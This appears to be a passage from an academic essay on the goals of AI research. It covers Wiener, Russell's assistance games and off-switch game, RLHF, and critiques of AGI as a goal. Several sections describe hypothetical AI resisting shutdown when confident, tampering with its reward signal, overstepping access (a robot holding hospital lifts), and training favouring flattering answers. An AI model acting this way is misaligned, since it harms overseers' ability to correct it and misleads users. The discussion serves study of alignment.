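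Wiener found the same pattern in stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener concluded that before people start a machine that runs too fast for them to interfere, they should make sure they have given it the purpose they "really desire". He had been giving similar warnings for a decade. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay he drafted for the New York Times in 1949, which the paper did not run at the time, predicting that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

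Wiener asked that people's understanding of their machines develop as fast as the machines' performance, and that scientists use their imagination to foresee where new powers might lead, but he did not propose a different kind of machine. He doubted that a servant could be both perfectly obedient and perfectly intelligent, since a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master. This is a difficulty for any proposal to keep intelligent machines under control, including Russell's.

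### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whom the checkers program had beaten, published a refutation in the journal Science in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared there. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has neither magical powers nor a will of its own. He wrote that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

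This is a reasonable account of where a machine's goals come from, but it doesn't answer Wiener's examples, none of which requires a machine with a will of its own. The factory owner asks for as many bottles as possible, and the machine makes them. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions may even support Wiener's case, because a programmer can write every rule and still fail to work out what follows from them, as Samuel presumably did when his own program beat him.

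Samuel held to his view for the rest of his career. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier, more cheerful essays, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified", because computers had done a great deal of good. He thought people who shared those fears were blaming the computer for human failings. But he admitted that Wiener had been calm in the early 1950s because he expected computers to remain far inferior to the brain in compactness and complexity, and that this gap was now closing. Samuel wrote that Wiener would have worried even more if he had foreseen these developments.

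Wiener's warning was about machines that act too fast or too irreversibly for people to intervene. Few such machines existed during the twenty good years, so those years are weak evidence against his warning. The computers of the time mostly processed records, and anyone could unplug them.

### Good and Weizenbaum

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a reason to think that the need for control might arise suddenly. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make,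 as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The Dartmouth proposal had listed self-improvement as one of the abilities to study. Good saw that everything else might depend on it. He still wanted people to build the machine soon, and thought human survival depended on their doing so. He mentioned the condition that the machine be docile only in a clause, and left others to work out how to meet it.

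Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had a different complaint. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to give certain tasks to computers, even if computers can do them. He meant work that calls for respect, understanding and love, such as a therapist's or a judge's.

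McCarthy opened his review, *An Unreasonable Book*, by calling Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". He complained that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by the authorities, because nobody can tell in advance what it forbids. The complaint has some force. If a program cured patients who could not get help anywhere else, someone who wanted to ban it would need to name the harm, and "lack of respect" is hard to measure. But a test of performance can't settle Weizenbaum's question, because a patient might reasonably want a human to listen to her even if a program's advice were better.

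Weizenbaum thought that benefiting people meant not building some machines. Wiener and Good expected the machines to be built and worried about their purposes. Russell also starts by expecting them to be built.

### Russell's argument

Russell's case for changing the goal of AI goes roughly as follows:

1. Machines will probably become better than people at making decisions that achieve an objective in the real world.
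2. People can't state their own objectives completely and correctly.
3. The more capable a machine is, the more damage it can do in pursuit of a wrong objective.
4. So people should not give capable machines fixed objectives. They should build machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are.

Russell's claim about AI capability doesn't depend on when such AI arrives. Writing before ChatGPT, he thought general-purpose AI still required breakthroughs that nobody could predict, but he saw no fundamental obstacle, and asked what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms can outperform the brain. When people said it was too early to worry, he asked when exactly they would start to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. Others had compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, but he thought a better comparison was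 spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

In games such as Go, people can state their objective because the rules define winning. In medical treatment, however, the relevant preferences belong to patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody knows all of them when a case begins. Russell points out that people in stories who get three wishes use the last one to undo the other two. They understood their wishes but had not thought of everything else they cared about.

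People can correct an objective once they see what is wrong with it, as they do with most software, as long as mistakes are small and the machine lets people correct them. The hospital robot described earlier, which loses a point for every minute it takes to deliver blood samples, shows how both conditions can fail. Suppose its designers never mentioned the lifts. The omission does no harm while the robot can only drive along corridors. An upgrade that lets it send commands to the building's control system gives it more ways to achieve the same objective, and it may find that holding every lift at its own floor saves six minutes. Patients on their way to surgery then have to wait, and the objective doesn't penalise the robot for delaying them.

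A sufficiently capable robot might also infer that it can't deliver samples while switched off. Russell argues that a machine is more likely to achieve almost any objective if it stays on and acquires more resources, so it needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. He suspects that something similar has already happened on a smaller scale on social media. A program that chooses posts to maximise clicks can learn what people like, or it can gradually change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. It is hard to establish how often programs have changed people in this way.

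Russell concludes from this that the standard model "is a mistake", despite what researchers have achieved with it. Researchers took a definition of intelligence that suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and applied it to machines. Machines have no such entitlement, so it makes little sense to judge them the same way.

### A new definition of AI

Russell wants AI to move from "a unary notion of intelligence as the optimization of a given objective" to "a binary notion of machines that are provably beneficial for humans". A unary property, such as height, belongs to one thing, while a binary property is a relation between two, such as a key fitting a lock. Judging a machine under the standard model requires looking only at the machine and its objective, but Russell's definition also requires looking at the people it serves. The same machine might therefore be good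 for one household and bad for another.

The change would make safety part of what it means to do AI. Russell remarks that civil engineers say they design bridges, without adding "that don't fall down", because nobody would call a plan for a bridge that falls down a design. He wants AI researchers to think of their own work in the same way.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he gives three principles for building such machines:

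1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

These principles are instructions for designers, not rules to be programmed into a robot. Russell uses "preference" to mean how a person would rank entire futures, including what happens to other people and to later generations. He uses "behaviour" just as broadly, to cover choices, commands, requests, failures to act, and the objects and institutions that people have made. In the slides, Russell had used "values" where the book has "preferences". "Values" could suggest a moral code for the machine to adopt as its own, whereas a machine that follows the principles would serve both a vegetarian's preferences and a meat-eater's.

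### Assistance games

The assistance game is the mathematical version of the proposal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In the simplest case, the two players, a person and a robot, receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, and revises it as the two act.

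Suppose that the hospital robot starts work on the night shift and gives equal chances to two possibilities, that the nurse in charge cares more about quiet or that she cares more about speed. It then sees her walk the long way round a ward of sleeping patients. A nurse who cares more about quiet would do this nine times out of ten, and one who cares more about speed only twice. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she cares more about quiet becomes

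(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

The robot should now usually take the quiet route, but it still has a reason to ask her before doing anything noisy.

Researchers already had a method called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out what rewards would explain their behaviour. Russell explains that an assistance game differs because the person's behaviour depends on the robot's presence. The nurse may take the long way round to teach the robot, or she may tell it to be quiet, and the robot can take its own presence into account when interpreting what she does. The robot also has to learn what she wants without wanting it for itself. If it sees her drink coffee, it should bring her some, not try to get coffee for itself.

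In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program's goal is to maximise the reward signal, so a clever enough program might seize control of whatever produces the signal and give itself a perfect score. In an assistance game, the signal is instead a human action that carries information about the true reward. Russell observes that a robot that tampered with this signal would only lose evidence about the true reward.

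Russell lists several results proved within the framework. Under certain assumptions about the robot's prior, the person is never worse off on average for having the robot. A robot that doesn't know how people value some feature of the world will generally leave that feature alone. Even a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences will tend to give the person more options. The best-known result concerns whether the robot will let someone switch it off.

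### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, analyses a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know whether a person would like the result. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Say the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth nothing either way.

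| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act at once** | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defer to a person who judges correctly** | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring to the person is worth three times as much as acting, because she stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot leaves its switch alone without a rule against touching it, because its only objective is the best result for the person, and her reaching for the switch is useful evidence of what that result is.

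The example also shows why a designer can't get the same effect by giving the robot an average objective. If no more information can arrive, a robot will treat an action with a 0.6 chance of +10 and a 0.4 chance of −10 the same way as an action it knows is worth exactly 2. Russell makes the general point that uncertainty about the objective makes a difference only when the machine can learn more about it while it is running.

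People don't always judge correctly, however. Suppose that the person makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

With an error rate of 0.1, deferring to the person is worth 5, much more than the 2 the robot gets by acting at once. At an error rate of 0.4 the two options are worth the same, and above that the robot does better to ignore the person.

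More generally, let *p* be the probability that the action is good. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. For an action that is more likely good than bad, deferring is therefore better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the person is wrong less often than the robot would be if it went ahead. A robot that is 99 per cent sure that the action is good will defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by deferring to anyone, and every machine with a fixed objective is in this position.

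So the robot becomes less willing to be switched off as it learns. Russell accepts this, and if the robot's confidence is justified, it is hard to object on the person's behalf, since deferring to her would give her worse results by her own standards. People who want an off switch in case a machine is confident but wrong will find this less reassuring.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Andrew Garber, Russell and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025). They found that even when a robot is helping a perfectly rational person, its best choice is sometimes to avoid being switched off, because it has information that the person lacks. Surprisingly, letting the two communicate a little can make the robot defer less.

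### Confident and wrong

A robot can follow Russell's principles exactly and still ignore a person when her judgement would have helped, because the robot's prior can be badly mistaken. If the same action is good with probability 0.6 and the person errs one time in ten, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5. A robot that wrongly believes the action is good with probability 0.95 calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts.

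Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that a system might ignore a command to shut down if its programmers had made mistakes in its prior or in the range of preferences it considers. Russell's main safeguard is to give some probability, however small, to every preference a person could logically have, so that evidence can always raise the probability of the right one. But the system could still start with that probability so low that it does a lot of harm before it sees enough evidence, and nobody knows how to compute with every logically possible preference.

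The proposal therefore reduces Wiener's problem but also moves it to other design choices. Designers no longer have to write down the right purpose, but they must choose a prior and a theory of how behaviour reveals preferences. An error in either may be harder to notice than an error in a fixed objective, but easier to recover from, since a robot that is still unsure will ask.

### People who don't do what they prefer

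Russell admits that human actions often fail to reflect human preferences. If someone loses a game of chess by making a bad move, a machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that they had wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs a model of how people think, including how they divide a large task into smaller ones. Someone writing an essay decides to draft the introduction, then a paragraph, then a sentence, rather than comparing all possible sequences of words. An observer who doesn't know which of these tasks the writer is working on will make little sense of the keystrokes.

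In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that more data on what people do would not be enough to infer what they want, because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they choose. A player who wants to lose and always picks the best move for losing makes the same moves as one who wants to win and always picks the worst move for winning. No amount of observation can distinguish these two players, and preferring the simpler explanation doesn't reliably help.

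People nevertheless work out what others want every day by relying on assumptions about human nature, such as that hardly anyone wants to be in pain. A machine could use the same assumptions, which seems good enough for ordinary cases. But somebody has to supply them, and the third principle, which makes behaviour the ultimate source of information, doesn't specify where they should come from.

Preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person as she was in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or some average of the two. A machine with influence over her could also alter her preferences until they are easy to satisfy, as governments have long done with propaganda. Forbidding machines to affect preferences at all would be wrong, because a good teacher changes what pupils want, and infants have to acquire their adult preferences somehow. Russell treats the distinction between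 education and manipulation as an open problem for philosophers and social scientists as much as for programmers.

### Conflicts between people

The simplest assistance game has one person, but most of what a hospital robot does affects many people. If it carries one patient's samples first, another has to wait. It could add up the benefits, but then it has to compare how much the delay matters to each patient, and economists have argued for a century about whether such comparisons mean anything. Suppose the robot estimates that going to Ann first is a gain of 3 for her and a loss of 2 for Ben. It can't tell from either patient's behaviour how the units on their two scales compare. If it had measured Ben's preferences in units half the size, his loss would be 4, and the robot would go to him first.

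Russell lists other problems of this kind. Some people want others to suffer, and a machine that gave everyone's preferences equal weight would help them a little. The economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving such preferences out, which seems right but requires the designers to decide which preferences to exclude. Other preferences are relative, and no machine can satisfy two neighbours who each want a bigger house than the other's.

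These problems are much older than AI, and any government that builds a road has to deal with them. They don't count against Russell in particular, since a machine with a fixed objective also favours some people over others, even if nobody has noticed. But they do mean that "provably beneficial" can have a precise meaning for one person well before it has one for humanity.

### Whether preferences are the right target

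Other critics think preferences are the wrong target, even if machines could learn them perfectly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of the content of human values, and that people can have reasonable values without a consistent ranking of outcomes. Someone choosing between careers in music and medicine, for example, may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. They propose instead that AI systems should meet standards suited to their role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

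Society already holds professionals to standards that override their clients' preferences. A good accountant serves her client but won't falsify the accounts, however strongly the client prefers it, and nobody has to calculate every taxpayer's preferences to see why. Russell could answer that preferences, as he defines them, cover entire futures and so include a person's concern for honest accounting. That is true, but the broader preferences become, the less any observable behaviour reveals about them. The people who negotiate professional standards will also presumably consult their own preferences.

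Some reviewers of *Human Compatible* doubted the danger it describes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing in the New York Times, questioned whether a machine could be generally intelligent without the common sense, values and social judgement that would stop it from pursuing a disastrous plan. The philosopher David Leslie, writing in Nature, found it hard to see any intelligence in Russell's imaginary robot, which suffocates humanity while removing acid from the oceans.

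This dispute is partly about the meaning of "intelligence". If intelligence includes good judgement about ends, then Russell's robot isn't intelligent, but it would still suffocate people. Mitchell's stronger point is that machines might in practice acquire the values along with the ability, as children usually do. Language models give her some support, since they learned about human morality from the same text as everything else. But a system can know what people value without acting on it. Russell doesn't think designers can avoid the problem by omitting explicit goals, which he compares to taking the steering wheel out of a car to drive straight. He also doesn't think that relying on teams of people and machines would solve it, because a team has to share a goal.

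Even if all the technical problems were solved, people would still have to use the solution. Russell expects industry to support rigorous standards, because one company's failure could damage the rest. He is less hopeful about enforcement, because the world has done badly at suppressing malicious software and a criminal could build a machine of the old kind. He also fears that people might let helpful machines run everything until they forgot how to do it themselves. A machine that understood people's long-term preferences might hold back so that they had to make an effort, but they could easily choose to build one that helped slightly more.

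### How far developers follow the proposal

The companies that build large language models do train them on evidence of what people want. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices, commonly by the formula

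P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits Russell's third principle, because the objective is learned from human behaviour rather than written by hand. It doesn't fit the second, which requires the machine to be uncertain about the objective. Once the reward model is finished, the language model maximises its scores, as in the standard model, and usually has no measure of how uncertain they are. The choices also come from raters the company paid to compare answers, who may want different things from the eventual user. Because raters reward what looks good to them, training can favour answers that flatter or mislead. In an assistance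 game, a rater's approval is fallible evidence of what would help her, so a robot that solved the game properly would gain nothing by fooling her.

Developers have also begun to write down how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both ask a model to work out what its user is trying to achieve, which is similar in spirit to an assistance game. Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current stage of development, partly because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone, including Claude, knowing.

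That is much the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, but the deference has a different source. Russell's robot defers because it has calculated that this is best for the person. Claude is supposed to defer, even when it is confident that it is right, because its developers asked and trained it to. This deals with the confidently mistaken machine more directly than the off-switch game does. But nobody has proved that a model trained on such a document will follow it, so developers have to find out by testing.

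Companies don't train their models with assistance games partly because the games are extremely hard to solve. The robot has to plan while keeping track of everything the person might want, and it needs a realistic model of how people behave. For years researchers solved only very small examples. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues presented what they describe as the first method that works on a larger scale. Their assistant had to help a person build in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities the person had in mind.

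Their method adapts AlphaZero, the program DeepMind used to master Go and chess. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and what reward each action will bring, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for helpful moves. This assistant did better than those trained by imitation or by simpler kinds of reinforcement learning. When real people used it, they needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings.

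A Minecraft building is a much easier target than most human aims. The player in the experiment had a definite design that never changed, and the researchers could check every block against it. No one else has a comparable plan of what a hospital patient wants from the rest of her life, and she may not have one herself.

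## The view that AI research should have no single goal

Russell wants to give AI research a better goal, but other critics doubt that such a large field should have a single goal at all. Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues from universities, companies and non-profit organisations argued this in a 2025 position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. They want researchers to stop using AGI as a "north-star goal", partly because they object to supposedly neutral definitions of intelligence, but they also have other reasons.

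### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", or bad habits in choosing research goals. They think that talk of AGI makes all of them worse.

1. **Illusion of consensus.** People who use the same word assume that they want the same thing. When a company announces that it is close to AGI, one reader may imagine a machine that learns as quickly as a person, and another a machine that does office work. Neither has any reason to notice that they disagree.
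2. **Supercharging bad science.** Vague goals make it easy to claim success afterwards. One team built a model that could link objects in a picture to their wider context, and called this evidence of "imagination". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that using an everyday word let the team avoid asking whether the model had anything like the human ability.
3. **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers present a choice about values as a technical one. In 2019 Warne and Burningham recommended a purely statistical definition of human intelligence because cultures define it differently. But somebody still has to choose which mental tests go into the statistics.
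4. **Goal lottery.** Luck or incentives can lead a field to adopt goals that have little merit. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, while industry bet heavily on expert systems, which applied rules supplied by human specialists.
5. **Generality debt.** Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers can test a bridge under the loads it will carry, but nobody can do the same for a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment".
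6. **Normalised exclusion.** Developers leave out people who would have noticed a problem. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, and more than eight years later the big technology companies had still not properly solved the problem.

Most of these examples have little to do with AGI. The photo software did one narrow job, and researchers were neglecting neural networks long before anyone used the term AGI. So the examples are better evidence that the traps exist than that AGI makes them worse. The connection to AGI is clearest for generality debt, since a developer with a narrow goal has to decide early what the system is for. On exclusion, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reasonably argue that a machine meant to do almost everything will affect far more people than its developers consult, and that a few large companies make most of the decisions because building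 it takes so much computing power.

### Three recommendations and a fallback

Their first recommendation is to state goals much more specifically. A hospital might ask for a system that halves the number of patients whose kidney disease is missed at their first appointment. Doctors could check whether it worked, and a patients' group could argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. Both would be hard if the goal were "general medical intelligence".

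The second is to pursue many goals by many methods, for example by sharing computing power more evenly among projects instead of spending most of it on AGI. The third is to let more people help choose the goals, including users, experts in other subjects and the workers who label training data. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research suggesting that varied groups solve problems better, so they expect wider participation to make the research better as well as fairer.

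If researchers still want one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This resembles Russell's proposal, but he wants to build the goal into the machine, which would learn what people want from their behaviour. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to discuss what would benefit them before researchers decide what to build. Russell's hospital robot could learn how a nurse wants her blood samples delivered without anyone asking whether she would rather have another colleague than a robot. Russell also expects general-purpose machines and wants to make them safe, while Blili-Hamelin and colleagues question whether generality is worth pursuing.

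"Benefiting human beings" is at least as vague as "AGI", so as a slogan it could create the same illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly avoid this by offering it only as a fallback. They also point out that there are established ways to test whether a technology meets the needs of patients or other users, but no agreed way to test for AGI.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

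In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in algorithms, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that much of the motivation for building AGI comes from seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance people. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists look forward to minds far beyond those of present-day humans, in some cases spread across space. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

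According to Gebru and Torres, these movements descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two, Torres says that eugenicists developed transhumanism in the early twentieth century by asking why they should stop at perfecting human beings when they might create a superior species. Gebru had expected only a subtle connection with AGI, but she changed her mind after reading Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI" and also wrote a cosmist manifesto.

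Gebru and Torres think that the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ, and many of their prejudices, survive among people who want to build AGI. They argue that billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have given them far more influence than they would otherwise have. Jaiswal (2025), summarising the paper, notes that it does not claim everyone working on AGI shares these views. Gebru and Torres see the hope that AGI will create a utopia and the fear that it will destroy humanity as linked, since people who hold both can present building AGI as a safety project. This allows companies to call themselves protectors of humanity's future while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products do now.

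They advise building systems with well-defined uses, because nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply published in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts that the idea reveals assumptions that people in Silicon Valley often share without noticing. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to transcend humanity, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements. Brennan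 also thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about the factual question of whether AI could cause human extinction within a few decades.

Brennan is right that a shared history doesn't commit people to shared beliefs. An idea's history doesn't discredit it either. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical concept of correlation, and scientists have good reason to keep using it. The historical argument also explains the recent funding better than it explains the goal, since Turing and the Dartmouth group wanted machines to match human intelligence decades before most of the seven movements existed. But Brennan is mostly answering Torres's other writing, and doesn't answer the argument about testing, which doesn't depend on where the goal came from.

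### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both the utopian and the apocalyptic view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

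Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing a method can be quick, but building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them take decades. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers around production lines.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. The tool had the kind of narrow, well-defined purpose that Gebru and Torres recommend, which shows that such a purpose doesn't make a system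 safe. But the narrow purpose did make the failure easier to find, because researchers could count the cases the tool missed.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI is a poor milestone. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but this is weak evidence of whether it could practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject. Defining AGI as a machine that can do all economically valuable work is also difficult, because the list of valuable tasks keeps changing. Once a machine automates a task, the task becomes cheap and people move on to other work.

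Supporters of this view would rather ask how much power an AI system has to change its surroundings, and who controls that power. They think most of the benefits and risks come from using AI rather than developing it. If so, a hospital manager deciding which AI system to install may have more effect on patients than a researcher choosing a north-star goal.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction proved false, that could count against their view. People often give to charity willingly, so a machine could be far better than professional fundraisers at collecting donations without refuting the second prediction.

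The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs but not their view of the risks. According to their account in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies can release.

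Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They reply that restrictions on releases would gain only a few months, because competitors soon catch up, and would have to become harsher over time. They would prefer governments to invest in "resilience", for example by helping schools, hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their computer systems before attackers do, though they admit that the United States government has not been good at this. So AI could be a normal technology for employers and still be unusually dangerous for a hospital with poor computer security.

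*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people adapted to electricity too, though the comparison is limited because electricity did not make decisions.

### Who decides what counts as a benefit

Nearly everyone in this debate, including the companies, wants AI to benefit people, but they disagree about who should decide what counts as a benefit. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on Gebru and Torres's critique of movements that promise to liberate humanity. It argues that the humanity these movements have in mind does not really include Black and marginalised people. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a related suspicion that elites worry most about human extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them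 unless it harms everyone.

Suppose a hospital replaces its interpreters with a translation program. Patients who speak rare languages get help at any hour, but the interpreters lose their jobs, and the program sometimes makes mistakes that are hard for patients to notice. Researchers can measure these effects, but the measurements don't determine how many mistakes are acceptable in exchange for constant access to help. A company that makes this choice alone may sincerely believe it is benefiting humanity.

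Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that the people affected should be able to question such choices, argue about them and hold someone responsible for the result. One reason is that these people know things developers don't, as the interpreters would in this case. Another is that people have more reason to accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair say in it and can try to change it later. The philosopher Iason Gabriel made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He expected people to keep disagreeing about morality, so he thought AI developers should look for principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair, instead of trying to identify the true moral theory.

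In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write a model's rules. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Anthropic already trained its models to judge and improve their own answers using a set of written principles, called a constitution. The researchers asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative in age, sex, income and region, what principles an AI system should follow.

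The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept statements that had wide support across the groups. They then removed duplicates and rewrote the remaining statements as principles for training.

The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, but put more emphasis on impartiality and on meeting the needs of disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and compared them. The two models scored about equally on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as disability and age. Anthropic later took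 a principle on disability rights from this experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

This is good evidence that a company can use public input without making its model worse. It is weaker evidence that public input reduces bias, because the researchers tested only one public constitution, and the wording of a few principles may have caused the reduction.

The method also avoided the hardest disagreements, because the researchers left out statements that divided the groups, such as those about whether individual liberty should come before collective welfare. A procedure that keeps only what most people agree on can't settle a dispute like the one over the interpreters. Anthropic also chose the question and remained free to ignore the answers, and only Americans took part, although people in many countries use its models. Above all, the participants were asked how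 a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build more capable models or what else its researchers might work on.

Letting the public decide those larger questions would also create difficulties. A majority may vote for something that harms a minority, and most people have little time to study AI research. Democracies deal with these problems through constitutional rights and elected representatives, but no obvious equivalent exists for a technology that companies in a few countries develop for users almost everywhere.

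### The case for keeping a common goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers could fix the problems with AGI as a goal by defining it better. Their main example is the levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, which resemble the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Regulators could link particular risks to each level, which would make some of the hidden value judgements explicit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a better definition working. They still want to drop the goal, partly because people often like AGI for giving the whole field one vision, which conflicts with having several goals. They also think people now attach so many hopes and fears to the word that a careful definition won't stop the hype.

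The point about hype applies more to the term "AGI" than to the goal it names. Researchers adopted the term because "artificial intelligence" had come to cover too much, and another name for the same goal would probably attract the same hype.

A more serious objection is that a field with many separate goals may scatter its effort. Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a particular subject. For example, teams once spent years building translation systems, but a developer can now make a translation app fairly easily with a general language model. A funder who wants fifty specific benefits might therefore get more of them by paying for one general method than for fifty specialised ones.

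Narayanan and Kapoor accept Sutton's lesson about methods but deny that it applies to products. Social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, but they still need about a million lines of other code to make their recommendation systems work. The translation example also supports the case for varied goals, because the transformer came out of work on translation. If every AI researcher had abandoned neural networks when they were out of favour, there might be no language models today. So the evidence for general methods is strong, but it doesn't show that everyone should aim at general intelligence.

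Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that a shared goal can be essential when people have to act together, as with climate change. People who accept Russell's argument may think that controlling very capable machines is another such case, because one careless developer could endanger everyone. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that control can come from many separate safeguards, the field has much less need to agree on a goal.

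## How and why public benefit became a stated goal

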